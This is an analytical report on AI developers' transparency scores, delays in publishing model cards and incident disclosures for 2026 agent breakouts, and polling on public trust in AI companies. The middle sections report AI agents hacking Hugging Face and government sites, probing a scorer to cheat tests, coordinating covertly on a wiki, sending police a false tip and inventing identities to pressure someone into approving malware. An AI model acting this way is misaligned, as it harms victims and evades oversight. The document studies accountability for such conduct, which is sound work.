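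Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The table compares these grades with the earlier scores. A dash means the study didn't cover the company.

| Company | Transparency index, all questions (of 100) | Transparency index, risks and safeguards (of 10) | White House commitments | Safety index, information sharing | Safety index, overall |
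|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 9 | 53% | – | – |
| Anthropic | 46 | 7 | 80% | B+ | C+ |
| Google | 41 | 3 | 77% | B- | C |
| Amazon | 39 | 5 | 67% | – | – |
| OpenAI | 35 | 7 | 83% | B- | C |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 2 | – | D- | F |
| Meta | 31 | 1 | 67% | D+ | D+ |
| Alibaba | 26 | 0 | – | D | D- |
| Mistral | 18 | 1 | – | D- | F |
| xAI | 14 | 0 | – | D | F |

The audits agree a fair amount. Among the companies that build the most capable models, Anthropic is first or a close second in every column, and it also had the best-scoring safety framework. Meta trails the other large American developers. xAI and Mistral score badly wherever they appear.

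The two studies differ most on IBM and OpenAI. IBM answered almost every question in the transparency index but could show that it had passed only about half of the White House tests, while OpenAI did best on the White House tests and scored 35 in the index. The studies measured different things. The White House commitments emphasise safety testing and research, which OpenAI writes about at length. A third of the transparency index's points are for information about what went into the model, and OpenAI got at most 3 of those 34 points. Differences in strictness are unlikely to explain the results, because two researchers, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, worked on both studies.

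Cooperation with the researchers also affects the scores. In the transparency index, companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and those that left the reports to the researchers averaged 25, partly because a company can supply facts that no outsider could find. But the companies that wrote their own reports also seem to be more open in general, since they averaged 4.6 points on six questions that anyone could check from public material, compared with 3.5 for the others. Anthropic scored 46 without writing a report, and might have scored higher with one.

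The Future of Life Institute had a similar problem when Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't answer its survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, an Agence France-Presse report. All four finished in the bottom half of the institute's index. Mistral, which came last, said the index doesn't suit its approach to developing models. Some safeguards, such as monitoring users, do make less sense for a model that anyone can download, but that wouldn't excuse a failure to publish a safety framework, which the panel also held against Mistral.

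Small changes in the safety index deserve little attention. The Future of Life Institute's two-page summary shows OpenAI falling from C+ to C since the previous edition, but OpenAI's score of 2.28 was only 0.02 below the threshold for a C+. The panel also includes people with strong views, such as David Krueger of the University of Montreal, who called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". A different panel might well have given different grades, though it probably would have ranked the companies in a similar order.

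Apart from the grades, the index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models came close to a danger threshold. Some now make a pause conditional on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had created a durable replacement. The SaferAI researchers had also found that some frameworks became weaker, often without a clear justification from the companies. A company that openly announces such a change can score higher on disclosure and lower on safety.

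All of these rankings are seriously limited because they measure only what companies publish. A developer could get full marks for disclosure with a report full of false test results, since the scorers had no access to the models' internal test records. Scores can also become targets, as O'Neill warned about league tables. After the transparency index's team began giving companies examples of good answers, IBM copied the format of the examples almost every time. IBM's answers may all be true, and a standard format makes them easier to compare, but part of its score of 95 reflects skill at filling in the form.

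None of the studies examined whether the public had noticed any of this. Ordinary users have probably never heard that Meta's transparency score halved, so the drop is unlikely to have reduced their trust in the company.

### Late and missing reports

People usually cite cases from 2025 as evidence of delay. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March that year and published a model card about three weeks later. It defended the gap by saying that the first release was experimental. Stanford HAI reports that British lawmakers criticized the company over its public commitments to release such documents.

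Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 and never published a technical report on it. Its model card included an estimate of the carbon emissions from training, but Meta disclosed so little about danger that it scored only 1 out of 10 on the index's questions about risks and safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 the same month without a system card, because it didn't consider GPT-4.1 a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July but didn't publish its model card until August.

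The delays in these cases were short, a few weeks for Google and xAI. But anyone could already use the models during those weeks, and a warning is most useful before people start relying on a product. Google's and OpenAI's explanations also show that a company can skip or postpone a report without openly breaking a promise to publish one, if it can call a widely available model "experimental" or decide for itself which models are at the frontier.

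Four cases that people remember because somebody complained can't show how common late reports are. The transparency index's finding that only 4 of 13 companies published risk results at release is better evidence, though the other 9 include companies that published nothing.

The leading developers seem to have been publishing more promptly since then. OpenAI and Anthropic released their cards for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on the same day as the respective models in September 2026. California's law now requires a report by the time of release, so this may reflect legal pressure more than a change in the companies' attitudes.

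The quality of the reports still varies a lot between companies. In the safety index, the three leading developers scored between B- and B+ for information sharing, and no other company scored above D+. The reviewers from the Future of Life Institute praised Anthropic for publishing its specification of how its models should behave and the standing instructions it gives them. They thought OpenAI had the broadest set of risk tests and the most varied outside testing, but wanted it to assess the dangers of internal use before a model was widely used inside the company. They found "gaping holes" in xAI's tests, including no data on whether its models could carry out AI research. Their evidence predates the September cards and the breakouts of July 2026.

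### What companies report about incidents

System cards mostly describe tests, and companies disclose much less about what goes wrong once people use their models. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviewed more than 150 documents from 13 organisations and rated their progress since 2025 on four kinds of disclosure. Partnership on AI is a non-profit coalition whose members include AI companies, so it has less reason than a campaign group to make them look bad.

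Partnership on AI rated progress on reporting incidents and policy violations as "moderate" among the leading organisations and "limited" among the rest. It rated the leaders' progress on publishing data about how people use their models as "significant". As a result, the public knows more than ever about what people use AI for and how it might affect jobs, but still can't tell how common serious incidents are. Companies report child sexual abuse material that people upload or generate, and they voluntarily report some security incidents. Partnership on AI found that companies often overlook broader harms to users and society, and that the prevalence of most other misuse remains unknown.

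This pattern makes commercial sense. Publishing usage data advertises a popular product, and warning about a security flaw helps other companies defend themselves. Publishing the number of users a chatbot has harmed does neither, and lawyers could use that number in court.

Partnership on AI was also concerned that recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly have companies share information in private. A regulator may therefore know much more about a company than these document reviews suggest, and the scorers could not give the company credit for what it shared privately.

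Securities filings are an exception to the voluntary system because companies can face legal penalties for misleading statements in them. Yet the comparison of AI incidents with company filings discussed earlier found that companies seldom added a type of risk missing from their filings, even after an incident.

A company only has to tell investors about material information, meaning information important enough to affect a reasonable investor's decision. An AI error that badly harms a few people may make no difference to the finances of a company worth a trillion dollars, so leaving it out can be legal. An incident's absence from a company's investor filings is therefore weak evidence that the company was hiding it. Companies without publicly traded shares, which for years included both OpenAI and Anthropic, don't usually have to make such filings.

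## The incidents of 2026: how long the public waited to learn of them

Incidents are the best way to measure delay in disclosure. In 2026, AI agents repeatedly did things to other people's computer systems that the agents' developers hadn't intended. The public learned of some incidents within days and others after about four months.

In the best-documented case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July during a test of their hacking ability. In June, another OpenAI agent that was researching spending on medicines broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI agents also spent about two months using a largely dormant German programming wiki as a message board, where they swapped tips on cheating in tests.

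Other developers had incidents too. During security tests, Google's Gemini hacked three companies, Anthropic's models three organisations and a Meta model one company. Another Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while practising tasks on random web pages. Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real person into approving malware. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI models, found failed attempts to hack a Canadian government archive and a US Department of Education website.

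The table lists these cases in the order the public learned of them. A dash means the accounts used for the table give no date.

| Developer and target | Event | Developer found out | Target told | Public told | Who made it public | Days from event to public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July (it already knew of the attack) | 16 July (attack), 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 5 and 10 |
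| Anthropic: three organisations | – | – | – | 30 July | Anthropic | – |
| Meta: one company | – | – | – | 5 August | Meta | – |
| OpenAI: German wiki | About two months, including part of June | – | – | By 5 September | Reuters | At least two months |
| Google: three companies | May | – | – | 18 September | Google, after a Wall Street Journal inquiry | 110–140 |
| OpenAI: Medicare statistics | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | Australia's prime minister | 97 |
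| Probably OpenAI: US Department of Education (failed) | – | – | – | 25 September | Transluce | – |
| Unconfirmed: Library and Archives Canada (failed) | 28 May and 9 June | – | 28 September | 28 September | Transluce | 123 and 111 |
| Anthropic: Philadelphia police | 18 July | – | – | 9 October | Anthropic | 83 |
| Anthropic: a software maintainer | Summer | – | – | 23 October | Anthropic | – |

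The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's August technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Most of the Medicare dates come from documents tabled in Australia's parliament. The dates for Anthropic, Google, Meta and Transluce are less certain because they come from the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), not from those organisations' own statements.

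Counted in a single time zone, OpenAI's warning came 83 days after the Medicare breach, and the public announcement came 97 days after it. Many reports date the breach to 18 June, the US date. Counting from that date to the Australian dates of the warning and the announcement gives 84 and 98 days.

### Time to find out and time to tell

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of tabled emails and text messages, dates the breach to the early morning of 19 June. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, 54 days later. The company took another 29 days to email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and the public learned of it 14 days after that.

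Better monitoring would have shortened the 54 days OpenAI took to find the breach, which it discovered only because the Hugging Face attack had led it to search its old records. A deadline would have shortened the 29 days it then took to tell Services Australia. California sets a 15-day limit for the incidents its law covers. Had the same limit applied here, counted from the day OpenAI found the breach, the agency would have heard by 27 August, two weeks sooner than it did but still 69 days after the breach.

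The Australian government shares responsibility for the last 14 days. OpenAI had emailed an inbox where the public reports security flaws, and nobody at the agency noticed for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator did not hear about it until nine days after the email arrived. Government staff also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to.

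OpenAI was much quicker to disclose the Hugging Face attack once it understood what had happened. Hugging Face had announced the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd activity in its systems. By 20 July staff had found evidence linking that activity to the attack and had told Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the link publicly on 21 July.

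But when OpenAI "found out" is debatable. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw an agent using a message board and internet access in late May, neither of which OpenAI had authorised. On 27 June another alert led staff to a hacking test in which agents were communicating this way, and on-call staff advised that it could continue. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service. They shut it down and tightened the controls, and hacking tests resumed two days later. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July response didn't know about the message board or grasp its significance.

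In May, two months before the July attack, OpenAI could have disclosed that its agents were getting onto the internet without permission, if the people who saw this had told someone with the authority to publish it. A reporting deadline that runs from discovery therefore needs to specify whose discovery counts. Otherwise a company can meet every deadline even if its engineers never pass on the early warnings they see.

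The delay in the Google case is harder to divide into time spent finding out and time spent waiting to disclose. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public. Gemini hacked the companies in May and Google confirmed it on 18 September, so they are probably counting from the day Google found out. If so, Google took about half of the total time to find out and knew for the other half without telling the public. In the Philadelphia case, either searching or waiting to disclose could account for nearly all of the 83 days.

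### Who broke the news

The developer was the first to reveal four of the ten cases in the table. A victim, a government, journalists or researchers revealed the other six. The dates don't establish that the public learns sooner when companies volunteer the information. The only volunteered case with an exact event date is the false police tip, which took 83 days to become public, not much less than the 97 days in the Medicare case. Hugging Face, a victim with a strong interest in warning its own users, was far faster than any developer.

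The hacks by Anthropic's, Meta's and Google's models allow a better comparison, because the same startup, Irregular, was running the tests. Anthropic disclosed its three cases on 30 July, after reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. Meta disclosed its case six days later, and a spokesperson for Irregular said Meta's case involved the same problem with the test environment. Google confirmed its cases 50 days after Anthropic's disclosure, after The Wall Street Journal asked about them. Google may have learned of its cases later than the other two companies did, but by early August any client of Irregular had a good reason to check.

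Even the voluntary disclosures were not entirely spontaneous. Anthropic's came nine days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, when journalists and politicians were already asking which other models had done something similar. On 25 September, a day after the Medicare news, OpenAI announced that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with several US government websites, though it found no evidence that any had been compromised. Transluce published its finding about the Department of Education the same day.

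The German wiki incident offers the strongest evidence that a company chose to keep quiet. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had written about it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them not to talk. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, which is narrower than denying that executives had. Independent researchers also found that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from addresses tied to OpenAI, and inferred that staff had noticed the activity and shut it down.

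This evidence doesn't prove who decided what, because the employees are anonymous and the researchers' inference is circumstantial. But OpenAI could best answer the accusation by disclosing when it learned of the incident, which it didn't do in its statement.

### The companies' explanations

One of OpenAI's two main reasons for the Medicare delay was the volume of records. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, said the company had sifted through 50 petabytes of data, with AI flagging material for people to examine, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. That volume plausibly explains why OpenAI took until August to find a breach in June, but not the 29 days after its security team had recorded the breach. Lehane accepted that OpenAI should have been "a lot faster".

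The other reason was that OpenAI wanted to finish investigating first. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, OpenAI apologised for the breach and its response. Fischer and Presta report that the company admitted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the apology to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), he said OpenAI had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

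Nine days later Lehane described the company's practice differently. He said OpenAI contacts an affected organisation immediately once it is "confident" that it has identified something. He gave no deadline, and said some governments want a thorough analysis while others want to know at once. That may be true, but waiting for confidence can take a long time. Lehane's version might not have required OpenAI to email Australia in August, as Kwon's would have.

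A good argument for waiting to disclose is that early accounts are often wrong. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, traces how Hugging Face's account changed. A fuller reconstruction on 27 July added details about access to customers' content. Hugging Face later corrected the length of the attack and its description of the datasets, and on 30 July it clarified that the maintainers of the test the agents were taking were not involved in the incident.

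A mistake like that can hurt somebody's reputation. Still, Hugging Face had said in its first notice that its assessment was incomplete. It had also advised customers to replace their access credentials, which would have been much less useful a month later. Having to make corrections seems a small drawback by comparison. Dubach also thinks Hugging Face expressed the right degree of certainty in the first notice.

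Partial disclosure causes a different problem when the company doesn't update it. On 28 July OpenAI (2026) added to its first statement that it had found no other activity as severe as the Hugging Face attack, though its models had misused a few accounts on other services. Two weeks later its security team had logged the Medicare breach, which OpenAI may well have considered less severe. When OpenAI published its long technical report on Hugging Face on 26 August, it had known about the Medicare breach for at least two weeks. Australia didn't learn of it for another two weeks.

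OpenAI argued that the wiki incident resembled misbehaviour it had already disclosed, and that the industry has no standard for reporting such cases. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reports that the company accepted the need for more transparency and promised to publish its own reporting framework. A standard would help developers decide which of their models' many oddities to announce. But if OpenAI did fail to warn the owners of a website that AI agents had edited more than 15,000 times, the lack of a standard is a poor reason for that failure.

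### How governments reacted

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised the delay and the use of a public inbox, and said he had expressed "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. His reaction matters for the argument about trust because the known damage was small. The breached website held aggregate statistics, and the government said the agent had not accessed personal information. *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (News, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had also accessed systems at three other Australian agencies, without reaching individual medical or crime records.

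A government can evidently treat delay as an offence in itself. It is harder to know whether Australian voters did, because they learned of the breach and the delay at the same time.

Australia set up a task force and a rapid review. Information Age writes that the incident gave the government more reason to introduce an AI safety law in 2027, which suggests that ministers were already considering one. Other governments also reacted, although Australia was the one OpenAI had kept waiting. On 13 October K. Shanmugam, a senior Singaporean minister, said his country and others had asked the major AI companies to share details of incidents immediately. The European Union's AI Office judged OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack insufficient and opened an investigation.

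US Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to Altman on 9 September about the German wiki, saying that the new evidence showed a "more sprawling and significant campaign" by the agents than OpenAI had disclosed (Blumenthal, 2026). Representative Pat Ryan complained that he and a colleague, Greg Casar, had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company had refused to answer. If Ryan is right, this is more serious than a slow investigation, because the company had been asked directly. It isn't clear how much OpenAI's leaders knew when the letter arrived.

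These reactions came from politicians, several of whom already wanted tighter rules for AI. They are evidence that delay angers people with power over the companies, and that it can do so in more than one country. By themselves, they don't show that the public trusts AI companies less.

### Outside investigators

Most of what the public knows about the Hugging Face attack comes from the two companies involved. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that neither had given the exact date of the attack, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions about it. OpenAI promised a technical report once its review was complete. It also invited three outsiders to examine the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group.

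In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) analysed more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had been communicating, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

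OpenAI first said that the agents wanted the answers to the test, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI had called its findings preliminary, so the difference isn't a sign of dishonesty. It does show that outsiders with access to the records can improve on the company's account within weeks.

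OpenAI limited the outside investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warning signs in May and a later break-in at OpenAI itself. In that break-in, agents could read 956 of the company's stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's own investigation was also out of scope. The outside investigators learned a great deal about the agents, but because of these limits they couldn't assess when staff first understood what was happening or whether the company could have told Hugging Face sooner.

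OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, except for a general description of its scope and terms. It allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning in the public version, while the private version had more than 100. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they note. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

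Critics thought these terms ruled out a truly independent investigation. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared the task to investigating a plane crash after someone has destroyed the wreckage, with only days to read thousands of pages of logs. David Krueger, who also sat on the safety index's panel, pointed out that groups like METR need to stay on good terms with the companies that give them access.

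The complaint about time is partly unfair. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but it invited the investigators back twice after they raised questions and noted gaps in the data, and they spent six days there in all. Six days was still very short for more than a thousand extremely long transcripts, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they call "often-unreliable". Krueger's point is stronger, and the investigators largely concede it. They write that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stand by their conclusions.

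Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that readers don't have to rely on the investigators' judgement. She thinks a careful reader can interpret the Hugging Face report about as well as she can, though she acknowledges that the team didn't publish the prompts it gave its AI tools. Publishing evidence would help people catch an investigator who is too friendly to a company, but it wouldn't help much with records the company never handed over. According to The Decoder, METR now says that investigators should be able to interview staff, see complete transcripts, run the models involved and search the training data for similar behaviour.

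### The cases nobody has reported

The table can't show what share of incidents companies disclose late, because it includes only incidents that have been revealed. OpenAI is checking its agents' tests back to November 2025, so more old cases may emerge. Developers that don't appear in the table may have had no incidents, or they may not have looked for any.

The table also probably understates how long the delays usually are. An incident disclosed within five days appears in it almost at once, but one that takes as long as the Medicare breach is missing for 97 days. If an agent broke into a government website at the start of October 2026 and disclosure took that long, the public would not learn of it until January 2027.

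The timing of the news can mislead people as well. The cases in the table became public between July and October, but those with exact dates happened between May and July. Much of the news in September was about incidents in May and June, so a reader could easily have thought that AI agents were getting out of control in September. The news came out then partly because the Hugging Face attack had led OpenAI to search its records.

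Reports can increase because people search more or disclose more, even if agents misbehave just as often as before. Anthropic accounts for three of the ten cases, more than Google and Meta combined, but it revealed all three itself.

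## What opinion surveys show about trust in AI companies

Most Americans distrust the people who run AI companies. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 September 2026, 74% of adults had little or no trust in these leaders, including 45% who had none. Only 3% had a lot. But much of this distrust seems to predate the summer's incidents, and the surveys provide little evidence that late disclosure caused it.

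Other pollsters asked different questions and got different numbers. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports a survey of 5,119 adults in February, five months before the Hugging Face attack, in which 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27% trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly. The newest figure, from Pew's *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (2026), is that 33% had confidence in tech leaders in November, a smaller share than for the other groups Pew asked about.

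These surveys asked different questions, so they don't show that distrust rose from 59% in February to 74% in September. Pew asked about companies and Quinnipiac about their leaders, and people can expect a company to make a decent product while disliking its chief executive. Gallup's question covered every business that uses AI, including banks and shops. Pew's November question was about tech leaders in general, many of whom don't develop AI models.

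The figure that journalists quote most comes from a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, which ended on 20 September. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. This question combines opinions of the companies with opinions of the danger, so someone who thinks AI is extremely dangerous may believe that even an honest and careful company hasn't done enough.

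### Fear of AI and the wish for regulation

Press accounts often conflate distrust of AI companies, fear of the technology and support for regulation. But a person can fear AI and trust Anthropic more because the company warns about AI's risks, or think AI is harmless and still want rules for companies they dislike.

Small differences in question wording greatly affect how much fear of AI polls find. Quinnipiac found that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. An ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults on 9–13 October found that only 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The results are closer than they look, because only 38% of Quinnipiac's respondents were "very" concerned.

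In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, more than for any other risk reported, including job losses (65%). News of the breakouts may have raised this figure, but there is no earlier one to compare it with. In Quinnipiac's September poll, taken after a summer of news about runaway agents, 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own.

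Most Americans also want AI development to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a report on its own poll published in September, found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 47% wanted companies to slow down and another 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% held that view in an October survey by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago. Pew had found 63% on a similar question in February, before the incidents.

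Support for regulation is even broader. In September, 86% of respondents told Quinnipiac that companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% disagreed. This support predates the incidents. In a Fox News poll published in May, 77% of registered voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

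People who want the government to regulate AI don't necessarily trust it to do so well. In Pew's February survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, while 59% had little or no confidence in the companies. This weakens the idea that private reports to regulators could reassure the public, because people will find such reports comforting only if they trust the officials who receive them. Pew asked about the national government, though, and people may have more confidence in a state agency like the one that receives reports under California's SB 53.

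### Questions about openness and honesty

Few survey questions deal with disclosure. The closest, which Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked in April 2025 and March 2026, is whether businesses are "doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI". In March, 76% said no and 12% said yes.

That is a poor result for business, but the question isn't specifically about AI developers or risks. It applies equally to a shop that doesn't tell customers a chatbot is answering their emails and a developer that withholds a bad test result. The answer changed little in a year when other answers changed a lot, which is more useful evidence than the result itself.

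| Answer | April 2025 | March 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses aren't doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI | 73% | 76% | +3 |
| The government isn't doing enough to regulate AI | 69% | 74% | +5 |
| The people leading AI development don't represent my interests | 37% | 47% | +10 |
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | 44% | 55% | +11 |
| AI will reduce job opportunities | 56% | 70% | +14 |

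The share of people who said businesses were too secretive (first row) did not rise along with the other rows, which suggests that growing anger about secrecy was not what turned people against AI that year. The largest increase was in the share who expected job losses. This evidence is not conclusive, because someone who already thought businesses were too secretive could become much angrier without changing their answer.

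The question about interests comes closer to measuring perceived integrity, since people who think AI developers don't represent them may also doubt their honesty. But the share who didn't know enough to say fell from 54% to 46%, while the share who felt represented stayed at 5%. Much of the increase may therefore have come from people forming an opinion for the first time, rather than losing trust they used to have.

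Surveys also provide little evidence about what would raise trust. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported independent safety standards, but the pollsters didn't ask whether people would trust a company that met them, and people may support standards for companies they would distrust anyway.

The pollster YouGov examined why more than 1,200 British adults felt as they did about AI, and found 14 common themes. TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* lists themes such as jobs, the environment, misuse, bias and regulation, but does not list secrecy or dishonesty. People who complained about how companies and governments manage AI may still have had secrecy in mind.

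### Whether trust has fallen

The two American survey series on trust in companies show little change overall. Gallup's measure of trust rose gradually for two years to 31% in 2025, then fell to 27% in 2026, which is still above its 2023 and 2024 levels. Pew's measure of distrust was 59% in both 2024 and February 2026.

Behind Pew's stable figure, supporters of the two main parties moved in opposite directions.

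| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |

A Republican president replaced a Democratic one between the two surveys. Republicans and Democrats could read the same system cards and the same news about late ones, so disclosure can't easily explain why one group became more confident in the companies and the other less. Party loyalty probably explains it, especially since the figures for government moved in the same directions by even more.

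Young adults are the clearest exception to the small overall changes. In Gallup's surveys, trust among people aged 18 to 29 fell from 30% to 20% in a year, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. The share of this group who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose by 13 points, to 75%. Job fears are a plausible reason for the fall in trust among people just starting their careers, though the surveys don't prove the link. Results for one age group are also less precise than those for the whole sample because they are based on fewer people.

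Pew has the longest series on attitudes to AI itself. In 2021, 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. IPS Journal gives Pew's figure for 2023 as 52%. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026) found the same share in a survey of 3,488 adults in late June 2026. Among people aged 30 and over, most of the rise came in the first two years. *Young Americans increasingly wary of AI* (Beril, 2026) reports that the share among those under 30 kept rising, from 31% in 2021 to 39% in 2024 and 55% in 2026. Pew finished its survey on 28 June, more than two weeks before Hugging Face announced the attack on its systems, so the 2026 figures predate any public news of the summer's breakouts.

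Surveys since then don't show opinion of AI clearly worsening. In September, 53% told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in March. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found an improvement. Favourable views of AI rose from 42% in its September survey to 46% in its 1–5 October survey, and unfavourable views fell from 51% to 45%, despite news in September of the German wiki, Gemini's hacks and the Medicare breach.

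The Reuters/Ipsos series moved the other way. In September, 39% of respondents said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest share since the series began in March. The rise may reflect chance differences in who answered rather than an effect of the late disclosures.

Each poll questions a sample, so its result would vary somewhat even if nobody changed their mind. The September poll had 1,277 respondents. Suppose the August one had the same number. The 95% margin of error on the difference between them is then

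1.96 × √(0.36 × 0.64 / 1,277 + 0.39 × 0.61 / 1,277) ≈ 0.038,

or about 3.8 percentage points. The two fractions measure the uncertainty in each poll, and the factor of 1.96 gives a range that should contain the true change 95% of the time. Here that range runs from a fall of about one point to a rise of about seven. If opinion hadn't changed at all, two such polls would still differ by three points or more about 12% of the time.

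The published margin of three points applies to a single poll, and the margin for a change between two polls is larger because both have sampling error. Reuters and Ipsos would have needed about 2,000 people in each poll to be reasonably confident that a three-point change was real. September had the highest figure, but that is little further evidence of a change, since one month would be the highest even if opinion had not changed.

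### Why polls can't isolate the delay

Even a large and certain rise in September would have had several possible causes, which a single poll could not separate. By the time the Reuters/Ipsos poll closed, the public had heard about the German wiki and Google's hacks. An Anthropic researcher had publicly quit over the danger of human extinction, and major AI companies had called for a slowdown, which 69% of respondents said they had followed in the news. Data centres had also become an issue in the campaign for November's midterm elections.

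Polls taken just before and just after a late disclosure would rule out some of these causes, but they would not separate the effect of the incident from that of the delay. Asking people whether they had heard about the delay would not solve this problem, because people who follow AI news closely enough to know when OpenAI emailed Services Australia differ from others in age, education and politics, and many already had opinions about OpenAI.

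### Britain and other countries

TechRadar reports that 59% of Britons had an unfavourable opinion of AI companies in a recent YouGov survey, compared with 54% for energy utilities, 52% for arms manufacturers and 50% for big technology companies. Social media companies did worse, at 64%. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* adds that tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular.

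Supporters of different British parties hold fairly similar views, unlike in the United States. The biggest differences are between people who use AI and people who don't. 76% of those who never use it had an unfavourable opinion of AI companies, compared with 34% of daily users. Using AI may improve people's opinion of the companies, but people who already dislike the companies may also avoid their products. American age groups don't fit the simplest version of either explanation. Adults under 50 are twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT, yet in Pew's February survey the under-30s were the most likely to expect AI to harm society.

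Attitudes are often more positive outside Britain and the United States. IPS Journal names South Korea, India, Nigeria and Sweden as countries where people are far more excited about AI, and suggests that trust in government is part of the reason. In the 2026 Edelman Trust Barometer, an international survey, at least half of respondents in each of these countries trusted their government to do what is right, compared with 39% in the United States.

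Four countries chosen as examples aren't enough to establish that explanation, and people in them may have other reasons for optimism. But the comparison is evidence against disclosure being the main influence on public attitudes. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish the same system cards worldwide, so differences in the cards can't explain why Swedes are more positive about AI than Americans.

### What people do

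Americans are using AI more, even though they say they distrust it. According to Pew, the share who use ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 44% in February 2026, though the question changed, which makes the 2026 figure less comparable with earlier ones. About a quarter of adults use a chatbot daily. Over roughly the same period, about half of Americans remained more concerned than excited about AI.

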